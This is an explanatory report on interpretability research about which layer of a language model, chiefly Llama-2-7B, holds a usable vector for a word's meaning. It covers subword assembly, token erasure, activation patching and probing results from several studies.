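# Choosing the layer from which to read a word's concept in a language model

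## What is a word concept, and what does it mean to read it from a layer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It turns each piece of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors a little, and the model uses the last layer's output to predict what comes next. As they pass through the layers, the vectors come to represent what the words mean. Researchers often want a single vector for a word's meaning, for example to compare *boat* with *ship*. The network doesn't store this vector under a label, so they have to take it from one position in the text and one layer, and the choice of layer changes the result.

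Much of the research on this choice uses Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. It is old, but several groups have measured its layers with different methods, so their results can be compared. The model has 32 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to the default Llama settings in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

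### Tokens and subwords

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rarer ones into subwords, tokens that are only part of a word. The cuts are based on statistics rather than meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the example of "northeastern", which the Llama-2 tokenizer splits into *_n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern* (the underscore marks the space before the word). None of these tokens is "north" or "east", and *astern* is itself a word with an unrelated meaning. Small changes in writing can also change the cuts. For example, "Hawaii" becomes two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

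The same word can also be split into tokens in more than one way. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) gives the example of "sampler", which a tokenizer might always split into *_sam* and *pler*, although *_sa*, *mp*, *ler* spells the same word. Experimenters take a word that has its own token, such as "table", split it into *_ta* and *ble*, and check whether the model treats the split version like the single token.

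In this report, "detokenization" means combining a word's subwords into one representation of the word, as it does in research on the insides of models. A plainer name for this is "assembly". In work on tokenizers, "detokenization" instead means joining tokens back into text.

### The residual stream

For each token, the model looks up a starting vector, called the embedding, in a table. Each layer then adds a vector to the running total at that token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

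A layer, or block, makes two additions. Leaving aside the rescaling that comes before each of them, and writing x(i) for the vector at position i, the update formulas that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out come to this:

m(i) = x(i) + attention(x(1), …, x(i))

new x(i) = m(i) + feed-forward(m(i))

Attention moves information between positions using several heads that work in parallel. For position i, each head assigns a weight to every position from the first up to i, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix, and adds up the weighted results. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. In its simplest form, it multiplies m(i) by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length.

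The vector at a position after any layer is therefore the embedding plus everything that attention and the feed-forward blocks have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and between positions. Researchers record the stream rather than some other quantity inside the network because it holds everything that later layers can still get from that position.

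### The last subword position

Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. "Northeastern" is split into *_n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*, and at every layer, the vectors at the first three are the same whatever tokens follow them. The position of *astern* is the first that can draw on all four tokens, so a vector for the whole word has to come from there or from later in the text.

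Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, illustrate the process with "unhappiness", which is split into *un*, *h* and *appiness*. Attention carries information from the first two positions to the third, where feed-forward blocks add a representation of the whole word to the residual stream. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, swapped vectors between runs of the model and found a similar pattern, in which attention carries a signal from the earlier subwords and the feed-forward block combines it with the vector already in place.

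The rule has two kinds of exception. First, context can make a word predictable before its last token. Feucht and colleagues point out that after *_The*, *_E* and *iff*, a model may already represent the Eiffel Tower. Second, the last subword position can come before the context that determines the word's meaning. In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) contrast "the bank of the river" with "the bank to save money". In both phrases, only "the" precedes "bank", so the two vectors at "bank" are identical at every layer. One remedy they tried was to feed the model the whole passage twice and read the word at its second occurrence.

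Liu and colleagues also average the vectors of all the tokens in a word instead of taking only the last token's vector. This makes no difference for a single-token word. For "northeastern", it would mix the last token's vector, the only one that can represent the whole word, with the vectors of the three tokens before it, so their layer numbers are not strictly comparable with numbers measured at the last token.

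### What the vector may carry

The vector at *astern*, the last token of *northeastern*, may carry any of three kinds of information. The token identity is which vocabulary entry stood at this position. The surface form is how the whole word is written, including that it has twelve letters, is split into four tokens and starts with *n*. The word concept, as we use the term here, is what the word shares with its synonyms and translations but not with words that merely look like it.

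The words *boat*, *ship*, *coat* and *bateau* (French for "boat") can help test whether a vector reflects a word's concept or its spelling. *Boat* is one letter away from *coat* but unrelated in meaning, while it means nearly the same as *ship* and looks nothing like it. If the vector for *boat* is closer to those for *ship* and *bateau* than to the one for *coat*, that is some evidence of a concept. If it is closest to the one for *coat*, it mostly reflects spelling. *Bateau* shares the letters *b*, *a* and *t* with *boat*, so some of their similarity could come from spelling. *Ship* and *bateau* are a stricter test because they have no letters in common.

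Most experiments test less than this definition requires. Kaplan and colleagues insert a recorded vector into a new prompt and check whether the model can repeat the word. Busigin and Pinter artificially split a word and measure how closely its vector matches that of the same word as a single token. They note that the single-token vector comes from the model itself and is not an external standard for the word's meaning. A vector could do well on either measure by identifying *boat* exactly, even if it were no closer to *ship* than to *coat*. These results show that the model has recovered the word, but testing whether it has also reached the concept requires comparisons with other words.

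### Two limits on the layer

Right after the embedding, the vector at *astern* is the same for every word that ends in that token. The model takes some layers to combine it with information from the rest of "northeastern", and a researcher who reads the vector before then gets only a piece of the word. This sets a lower limit on the choice of layer. The limit matters less for a word with its own token, because the embedding already identifies the word.

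The upper limit comes from training the model to predict the next token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by another matrix, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. In "The boat sank", the final vector at *boat* should therefore produce a higher score for *sank* than for *boat*. So the vector that describes the current word in the middle of the network has to describe the next word by the end. Liu and colleagues hypothesised this shift and found support for it in Llama-2, where lower layers did best on word meaning and higher layers served prediction. Kaplan and colleagues suggest the same shift as a possible explanation for why the current word becomes harder to recover in the later layers.

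The architecture doesn't determine where the upper limit lies, or require a sharp one. The stream is a sum, and the embedding of *boat* remains a term in it to the end. According to Elhage and colleagues, information that a layer adds persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some attention heads and feed-forward neurons do this by reading something from the stream and writing back its negative. A vector of 4,096 numbers also has room to represent both a word and a prediction. The shift from word to prediction is therefore likely to be gradual, and where it appears to happen will depend partly on the method of reading.

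### Two events under the name of erasure

Researchers describe two different losses of information in similar terms. Feucht and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take a vector from one layer and predict the token at that vector's position or a neighbouring one. At the last position of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy on the word's own tokens fell steeply within the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. At *astern*, for example, it quickly becomes hard to tell that the token was *astern* and that *he* came before it. This loss is token erasure, which Feucht and colleagues interpret as a by-product of the model forming the whole word.

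The other event, the loss of word identity, is slower. As the stream shifts towards predicting the next token, a method that recovered "northeastern" from a middle layer works less and less well at higher layers. Liu and colleagues describe something close to this when they write of higher layers "forgetting" the current tokens, but Feucht and colleagues use "forget" for the early drop.

Token erasure, if that interpretation is right, is a sign that the model is assembling the word and that a usable vector is near. Loss of word identity is a reason not to go to a later layer. A researcher who mistook token erasure for loss of word identity would conclude that the word was already fading and choose an earlier layer, where it had not yet formed.

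Both losses also depend on the tool used to measure them. If a linear probe cannot recover a token, the token is no longer available in a simple form, but some trace of it may remain in a form the probe cannot detect.

### Recording a layer, and counting layers

To obtain the vector, a researcher runs the model on a text and copies the residual stream at the chosen point, usually with a hook, a small function attached to one part of the network. Many open models run in the PyTorch software library, and PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* explains that the hook runs each time a part has computed its output and can change that output. *The Hook System* describes how TransformerLens, a library for this kind of research, names each point where a hook can be attached, such as the residual stream after block 5. A hook that only copies the vector leaves the run unchanged,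 but a hook can also replace the vector with one from another run. This is called activation patching, and Busigin and Pinter use it in their experiments.

A hook attached to a whole block records the stream, but one attached to the attention or feed-forward part may record only what that part adds. The two are easy to confuse because TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists a single hook name both as the stream after attention and as the output of attention. A reader can tell which one that hook records by checking whether the feed-forward step receives the recorded vector itself or the sum of that vector and the block's input.

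A simpler way is to request all layers at once from the Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the returned list contains the embedding followed by one vector per layer, so a 32-layer model gives 33 entries. The last entry does not always exactly match the model's final output, according to the same manual, because some models rescale or otherwise process that output before returning it.

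Layer numbers differ between papers partly because some authors count the embedding at the start of the list as layer 0, while others use 0 for the first block.

| Vector in Llama-2-7B | Feucht and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Busigin and Pinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −1 | 0 | input of Layer 0 |
| After the first block | 0 | 1 | output of Layer 0 |
| After the second block | 1 | 2 | output of Layer 1 |
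| After the eighth block | 7 | 8 | output of Layer 7 |
| After the last block | 31 | 32 | output of Layer 31 |

So Liu and colleagues' layer 8 is the output of block 7 in Busigin and Pinter's count. Feucht and colleagues also use the number 32, for the network's final output just before the model turns it into token scores, so their 32 may not be the same vector as Liu and colleagues' 32.

The following sections use each paper's own layer numbers. A shift of one layer hardly matters where a change spreads over ten layers, but it can matter a great deal at the bottom of the network. For example, Busigin and Pinter place the central step of assembly for two-token words in their Layer 1, which is the second block. A reader who took entry 1 from the Transformers list would get the vector from just before that step.

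## When have the early layers finished assembling a word?

The lower limit on the layer depends on how soon the last subword position has received the necessary information from the rest of the word. In Llama-2-7B, most of this information has arrived after three of the 32 blocks for a two-token word. The experiments behind this figure show only that later layers can finish the word from there, so they don't establish that the third block's output is the right vector to use.

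### Splitting words on purpose

To compare split and intact words, Busigin and Pinter took 8,933 English words that each have their own token in Llama-2 and split each word in two. They then measured canonicity, which is the cosine similarity between the layer-30 vectors at the last token of each version. Layer 30 is the second-to-last block. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a canonicity near 1 means that the split word's vector points in nearly the same direction as the intact word's.

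They measure so late because the score tracks the model's behaviour best there. At each layer, they checked whether splits with more similar vectors also led to more similar next-token predictions. This correlation was strongest at layer 30 and dropped sharply at the last layer. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Layer 30 is a good place to check whether a split changed the model's predictions, but these results give no reason to read a word's concept there.

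How well the model assembles a word depends on where the word is split. After *ad|vanced*, the model predicts nearly the same continuations as after the intact word, such as "technology". After *advance|d*, its predictions include "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". Likewise, after *media|n* it predicts "ation", which would complete "nation". In both failures, the model continues as if the last letter began a new word, even though the first token spells almost the whole word. A vector read at the final *d* would therefore represent "advanced" poorly, even at a late layer.

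### Tracing assembly to layer 1

To find out which parts of the network reassemble split words, Busigin and Pinter built more than 12,000 pairs of such words. The two words in each pair share one token, but the model reassembles one well and the other badly. For example, *po|or* and *err|or* share their second token, but "poor" scores 0.91 and "error" only 0.48. Similarly, *fo|lder* and *fo|od* share their first token and score 0.94 and 0.51.

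They then used activation patching. They took the output of one component at the second token of *po|or*, put it in the same place in the run on *err|or*, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. If that component carries what makes the word "poor", the second run should now end up near "poor" instead of "error". They report the result as a share of the gap between the two runs:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

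All three terms are similarities to the intact word "poor" at layer 30. "Failed" is from the untouched run on *err|or*, "successful" is from the untouched run on *po|or*, and "patched" is from the run with the replacement. The failed and successful similarities average 0.43 and 0.95, so a patch that closes half the gap brings the similarity to about 0.7.

When the first token differs between the two runs, only attention can bring the difference to the second position. No patch there had any effect before layer 1. The attention output of layer 1 then closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer, and three attention heads together accounted for 39%. When the second token differs instead, attention brings nearly the same signal from the shared first token in both runs, and patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward block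 of layer 1 closed 53%. These results are evidence that attention brings in information from the first token and the feed-forward block combines it with the second.

Attention always moves information between neighbouring tokens, so the effect might have nothing to do with words. To test this, Busigin and Pinter ran the same attention patch on pairs of ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. After the attention patch, the model's top next token also matched the one for the intact word in 28% of cases, up from 3.5%. With a patch from an unrelated word, it matched in 4% of cases.

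### Why a sufficient vector may not be a finished one

Because a single component gives only partial evidence, Busigin and Pinter also copied the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. For two-token words, copying it after layer 2 closed at least 80% of the gap. This does not necessarily mean that the word's vector is 80% complete by then.

However, they measured the result at layer 30, after 28 more blocks had worked on the copied vector. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying from a working run into a failing one shows which vectors are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The layer 2 vector of *po|or* is largely sufficient in this sense, because later layers recover most of "poor" from it even though the first position still holds *err*. The experiment doesn't compare the layer 2 vector itself with a finished vector for "poor".

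Copying the embeddings of both *po* and *or* into the other run would make that run identical to the successful one and close the gap completely, even though the model had not yet assembled anything. Copying only the last position is a stricter test, because the information must already have come together there. Even then, the information can be in a form that later layers can use but a direct comparison between words would miss.

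Busigin and Pinter also removed feed-forward outputs, one layer at a time. Setting layer 1's output to zero at the last position lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing layer 0's output lowered it by a similar amount. Canonicity stayed above 0.93 when they removed the output of any single layer beyond layer 3. This supports the view that the essential steps in assembling a word finish early, but several later layers could still contribute if the others compensate when one is removed.

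### More tokens take more layers

Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble at the last position. When only the first token differs, the stream at that position reaches the 80% mark at layer 2 for words of two tokens, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The third token adds three layers, and the next three together add only one.

The middle tokens help pass information from the first token to the last. Busigin and Pinter showed this by reversing the patch, replacing the vectors at the middle positions of a successful word with those from a failed one. The middle tokens were the same in both words, so any damage had to come from what those positions had picked up from the first token. Canonicity at the end of the word fell by up to 9% for three-token words and 21% for five-token words. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, about one layer later than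 the position before it. Information also arrives earlier when it has less distance to travel. If two three-token words differ in the middle token rather than the first, the last position reaches the threshold at layer 3 instead of 5.

At layer 2, the model would therefore be near the end of assembling two-token words but only midway through longer ones. Rare words tend to have more tokens, so vectors read at that layer could differ between common and rare words for reasons unrelated to meaning.

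Spelling out every word letter by letter is an extreme version of the same test. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with whole exam questions in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. At each layer, they counted the original tokens among the five vocabulary entries closest to any of that layer's vectors. Gemma-2-9B recovered most of the original tokens in early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter in early layers and most of the rest in middle to late layers.

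The late recoveries in Llama-3.2-3B contributed little to the model's answers, even though they look like evidence of slow assembly. Accuracy fell sharply when Yang and colleagues removed the directions of the original tokens from the stream starting at an early layer, but barely changed when they started after the late rise in recovery. Blocking attention between letters of the same token in the first five layers also reduced recovery in all three models they tested. Weak early recovery hurt Llama-3.2-3B, which lost 36 percentage points on an easy science test when the questions were spelled out, while Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5.

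### Position encoding changes the depth

Attention needs information about token positions to join neighbouring subwords. Older models such as GPT-2 add a learned vector for each absolute position (first, second, third) to the embedding. Llama and most newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, so that the match between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A third method, ALiBi, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

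Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models and found the same division between attention and feed-forward blocks in all of them. They put the depth at 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions. The table gives the first layer, counted from 0, at which copying the stream at the last position closed at least 80% of the gap.

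| Model | Position encoding | Blocks | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
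| OPT-1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Model size explains little of this. OPT-6.7B has the same number of blocks and the same vector length as Llama-2-7B, yet it reaches the mark at layer 10 instead of layer 2. The three Pythia models have identical rows, although their parameter counts differ sixteenfold. A rule such as "read at 10% of the depth" would therefore suit two-token words in Llama-2-7B but would be much too early in OPT-6.7B.

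Busigin and Pinter suspect that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first identify that token. They haven't tested this explanation, and with twelve models they can't rule out every other difference between the two groups as the cause.

Something close to that first step is visible in the weights of GPT-2 without running the model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) split the attention scores of the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. In one head, the token part gives higher scores to pairs that form words. For the token *iens*, the highest-scoring partner among all 50,257 vocabulary entries is *_sap*, which makes "sapiens", and the next is *Al*, which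 makes "Aliens". The position part gives higher scores to nearby tokens. So GPT-2 can attend to the right subword from its first layer, though its larger versions take until layer 7 to bring enough information together. Kamoda and colleagues also note that detokenization isn't confined to the first layer.

### Predicting failure from layer 2

If the outcome is largely settled early, an early vector should predict whether assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter tested this in Llama-2-7B with a simple probe. They averaged the layer 2 vectors for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, then subtracted the average for the lowest fifth to get a direction. The further a new vector lies along this direction, the higher the probe's predicted chance of success.

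Busigin and Pinter measured the probe's accuracy with AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.94 on words on their own. A second probe, trained and tested on words within Wikipedia sentences, scored 0.97. The first probe also scored 0.91 on new words in such sentences, so the direction isn't specific to isolated words. These scores are for clear cases, since the middle 60% of splits were left out, and would probably be lower for an ordinary list of words, where many fall in between.

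The probe could help screen out badly assembled words before an analysis. But its training labels come from canonicity, which requires an intact version of each word, and it is unknown whether the probe works for words that have none.

### Words that the tokenizer really splits

The main gap in the evidence is words like "northeastern", which have no single-token version and therefore no canonicity score. Rare words, technical terms and names of this kind depend most on assembly. Busigin and Pinter say their method can't show whether the same mechanism handles them. The word "poor" also appeared as one token many times in training, which may make it easier to recover from pieces than a word that only ever appeared in pieces.

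Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 words from books that Llama-2 ordinarily splits into several tokens. They made nonwords by shuffling tokens between these words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. At each layer, they classified the vector at the last token as a word or a nonword using its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was near chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and declined slightly after layer 20.

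The classifier might have detected tokens that often occur together rather than complete words. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the tokens so far also belong together but the word is unfinished. Accuracy was only 61%. The remaining mistakes at the last token suggest that familiarity plays a part, since the classifier labeled "Unitarianism" a nonword and "nonwith" a word.

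The slower rise here is compatible with the patching results. A nearest-neighbour classifier works only once the difference between words and nonwords has a large effect on the distances between vectors, while later layers can use a much weaker signal. Comparing word vectors by similarity is closer to what the classifier does than to what the later layers do, so layer 6 is a safer lower limit than layer 2 for naturally split words in Llama-2-7B. Even at layer 6, the classifier shows only that the vectors distinguish words from nonwords, not that they encode what the words mean.

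Attention weights show similar timing. Kaplan and colleagues measured how much weight the last token of 5,571 naturally split words gives to the token before it, and compared this with the weight single-token words give to the token before them. Split words gave more at layers 1 and 2 and less from layer 3 to layer 17. This fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that the transfer happens mainly at layer 1, although attention weights show only which tokens a head draws on, not what information it passes on.

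Names are a harder case. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports attempts to regenerate whole names from the vector of their last token, such as the final *t* of "Mandelbrot". Without context, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. With context, one of them, Phi-2, reached 93%. The paper concludes that models do not generally store the whole name at its last token. Exact reproduction is a strict test, since a vector could identify the mathematician without containing the full spelling of the name. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the last position always holds everything.

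### Lookup or composition?

Researchers also disagree about what the feed-forward blocks do with the information that attention brings them. Kaplan and colleagues describe retrieval from an inner lexicon, where the feed-forward weights store representations of known words and the right combination of subwords triggers the matching one. Busigin and Pinter argue that the blocks compute the result continuously from their inputs.

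The evidence for lookup comes from an ablation. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into *eat* and *ing*, then used the logit lens to find the feed-forward outputs that already resembled the full word. These came from about 5% of the layers. When they removed these outputs, the share of words the logit lens could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs made almost no difference.

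This is partly circular, because the same method chose what to remove and measured the loss. To avoid this problem, Kaplan and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names had been split. Accuracy fell from 88% to 74% when they removed random feed-forward outputs, and to 41% when they removed the ones that resembled the country's name. So those outputs matter for using the word as well as for reading it. But the ablation doesn't show whether a block retrieves such an output or computes it afresh.

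Busigin and Pinter base their case for composition on an experiment that multiplied the output of the layer 1 feed-forward block by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They argue that the lack of a jump rules out retrieval of separate stored entries. This doesn't seem to follow, because even if the block had retrieved a fixed vector, adding half of that vector to the stream could move the result part of the way. A more telling test would change the block's input in small steps and check whether its output jumps from one word to another.

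The two positions may also be closer than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because several stored vectors can combine to form a word, and the model may retrieve the same word at more than one layer. Busigin and Pinter find that attention supplies only a weak push towards the intact word's embedding, so the weights must hold most of the information needed to turn that push into the word.

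The balance may differ between models and between words. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the two halves of each word through a model separately and added their vectors. They then fitted one rotation for all words and checked whether each sum was nearest to the vector of the right whole word. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, it often was, at all depths. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the method worked moderately well for the embeddings but failed almost immediately after them, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of either non-linear composition or memorisation. In all six models they tested, words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot", were closer to their sums than words without, such as "limit", as one would expect if a model can build "hotpot" from *hot* and *pot* but has to know "limit" as a whole.

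Both accounts place the decisive steps in the early layers, so the dispute has limited effect on the choice of layer. It matters more for unfamiliar words, because if a model relied entirely on lookup, it would have nothing to retrieve for a word it had never learned, and no layer would contain a vector for it.

### Does pooling tokens into words contradict early assembly?

If a word is complete after a few layers, a model might be able to continue with one vector per word instead of one per token. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested this in eight models in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* At a chosen depth, they merged the vectors of each word's tokens into one and ran the remaining layers on the shorter sequence. The main task was to name a term from its definition, and they counted only items that the model had answered correctly before the merging. They conclude that composition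 is spread across the network and that models combine tokens late, which seems to contradict the early figures.

Their results for Llama-3-8B depend heavily on how they merged the tokens. The table gives the loss of accuracy.

| Depth of merging | Mean of the tokens | Sum of the tokens | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.0% | 24.9% | 100.0% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 5.7% | 94.6% |
| 75% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
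| 100% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 8.4% |

With the mean or the sum, the damage is large at the start and small by a quarter of the depth (about layer 8), as expected if the early layers assemble the word. The loss of 6% may understate the harm to split words, because most words in a definition are single tokens and merging removed only about a tenth of the positions. The first-generation Gemma-2B is an exception, losing 16% of its accuracy with the mean at a quarter of the depth and 31% at three quarters.

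Keeping only the last token tests more directly whether that position holds the word, and Llama-3-8B lost nearly everything in this test. Aljaafari and colleagues see this as a challenge to the widespread use of the last token as a summary. The result is hard to explain by missing word meaning alone, because Qwen-3B lost only 18% at the same depth, and it would be odd if one model assembled words at the last position and another of the same general design almost completely failed to. Deleting the other positions also removes anything else that later layers read from them. The control experiments average over all the ways of merging, so they don't show what the deletion breaks.

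The pooling experiments are therefore consistent with early assembly, but they are evidence against the idea that a model makes no further use of a word's earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also found that attention to those tokens rises above the single-token level again at several layers from 18 onwards. Reading only the last token's vector may therefore miss some of the model's information about the word.

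## When do the layers stop encoding which tokens were read?

At the last token of a multi-token word, the word's tokens become hard to read within about the first ten layers, an effect called token erasure. The identity of the whole word is lost much more slowly, and in many models a probe can still identify most words at the last layer.

### The early drop at the end of a word

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the last token of a name stores the tokens before it, for example whether the vector at *Wars* in "Star Wars" contains some encoding of *Star*. At every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, they trained separate linear probes to predict the current token, the next token and each of the three previous tokens. Each probe multiplies the vector by a learned matrix to score every vocabulary entry, and predicts the entry with the highest score. The training data was 428,000 tokens from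 the Pile, a large public collection of text.

The first test used names in short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7B and 5,495 for Llama-3-8B. At the end of the name, accuracy on the previous tokens and on the last token itself fell sharply in the early layers, although they had expected to find the earlier tokens there. They place the loss at around layer 10.

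The same pattern appeared for names in ordinary Wikipedia articles, so the short prompts don't explain it. The drop also appeared at the end of multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles (80,606 test cases for Llama-2-7B and 91,935 for Llama-3-8B). Feucht and colleagues found these words by splitting the text at spaces, so a short word with a comma attached probably counts as multi-token.

The drop was weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. At single-token names, the probes recovered the previous token almost every time. So being a name isn't enough to cause the drop, which appears where the model has several tokens to combine.

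For Llama-2-7B, Feucht and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that the probes were trained on too few examples of the tokens that occur in names. If that were the cause, accuracy should fall just as much for the first and middle tokens. They also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text and found similar rates for names and other sequences.

### Turning the drop into a score

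To find other sequences that the model treats as units, Feucht and colleagues defined an erasure score. Its core term is the drop in the probability of the correct token between layers 1 and 9:

δ(t, i) = P₁(t, i) − P₉(t, i)

P₁(t, i) is the probability that a layer 1 probe, given the vector at position t, assigns to the token i places away. P₉ is the same for layer 9. When i is 0, the token is the one at position t, and when i is −1, it is the previous one. For example, if the probability of *he*, read from the vector at *astern*, fell from 0.9 at layer 1 to 0.2 at layer 9, δ would be 0.7.

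The score for a sequence of n tokens is the average of 1 + 2n of these terms. One term measures how far the last token's own identity fades, and the others measure how far the two previous tokens fade at each position. A drop raises the score if the faded token is inside the sequence and lowers it if the token comes before the sequence.

"Northeastern" has four tokens and therefore nine terms. Six concern tokens inside the word, and three concern tokens before it. If the tokens in the first six terms faded completely and those in the other three stayed the same, the score would be 6/9, or 0.67. The negative terms help to reject fragments. "Calgary" consists of *_Cal*, *g* and *ary*, and if *_Cal* fades at the position of *g*, the fragment *g*, *ary* gets a lower score.

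Feucht and colleagues used the score to cut the 500 Wikipedia articles into units. In Llama-2-7B, they recovered about 1,800 different sequences, 44.9% of them multi-token words or names. But they found only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the text, partly because they kept only sequences that occurred more than once. With an end layer of 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead of 9, they found at most 0.3%. In Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or names, and many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". A high score is therefore some evidence that Llama-2-7B treats a sequence as a unit, but a low score is hardly any evidence that it doesn't.

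Phrases such as "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic" have some of the highest scores for Llama-2-7B. The vector at the last word of such a phrase may represent the whole phrase, so "Star Wars" is a poor place to read the concept of war.

### Why the early drop marks the start of the usable range

The model assembles the word in the same layers where information about its tokens fades. Busigin and Pinter found that assembly happens at layers 2 to 6, depending on the number of tokens, which is within the erasure score's window of layers 1 to 9. Feucht and colleagues add that the drop roughly coincides with a stage at which, according to earlier research, the model collects facts about a name at its last token. A vector at *astern* mostly identifies that token before the drop and is more likely to represent "northeastern" after it.

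This timing doesn't show that the model has to remove the tokens to form the word, and Feucht and colleagues present the connection as a hypothesis. The vector that represents the whole word may instead be so large that the tokens are hard to detect beside it. Either way, weaker traces of *astern* help someone who wants to read the meaning of "northeastern". For multi-token words in Llama-2-7B, this is a reason to read a few layers after layer 6, the earlier estimate of a safe lower limit. The drop isn't a reason to read later for single-token words like *boat*, which the model doesn't have to assemble.

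### The slower decline of the whole word

The same probes also detected a more gradual change in Llama-2-7B. On 273,000 tokens of ordinary text, their accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell with depth, while their accuracy on the next token rose.

Earlier work had linked this exchange to the training task. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) describes networks with the same design and training data but different training tasks. The researchers sorted 5 million vectors from each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much a vector's cluster reveals about the input token. In networks that predict the next token, this information declined from layer to layer as information about the next token grew. In networks that fill in masked words, information about the input token declined at first but returned in the top two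 layers, where the network has to output the current token. The study covers only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and clustering hides small differences between vectors, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

In a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, the shift from encoding the current token to encoding the next one happens fairly late and at different depths for different words. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's internal vectors with its vocabulary vectors and checked whether the current or the next token was among the five closest. The shift came at around layer 17 of 26. In a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform, however, the closest entry at *musical* was still "musical" at layer 20, while at *chord* it had changed to an unrelated word by layer 11. A single upper limit for all words is therefore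 only approximate.

### Lexemes fade, but inflection stays

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for the slower decline, covering 25 models and six languages. Li and Subramani recorded vectors at the last subword of words in full sentences, then trained probes to predict each word's lexeme (the dictionary word that *walk*, *walks* and *walked* share) and its inflection (such as the past tense that *walked* and *jumped* share).

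In the first layers, linear probes identified the lexeme in 80% to 100% of cases, and accuracy then fell with depth. Turkish had the largest drop, from 95% to 25%, while accuracy for Russian and Chinese stayed at 60% to 80% in the later layers. Late layers still encode some information about the current word, since probes identified its inflection at every depth with over 90% accuracy in most languages and 80% to 90% in Turkish. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features because these limit which word forms can appear.

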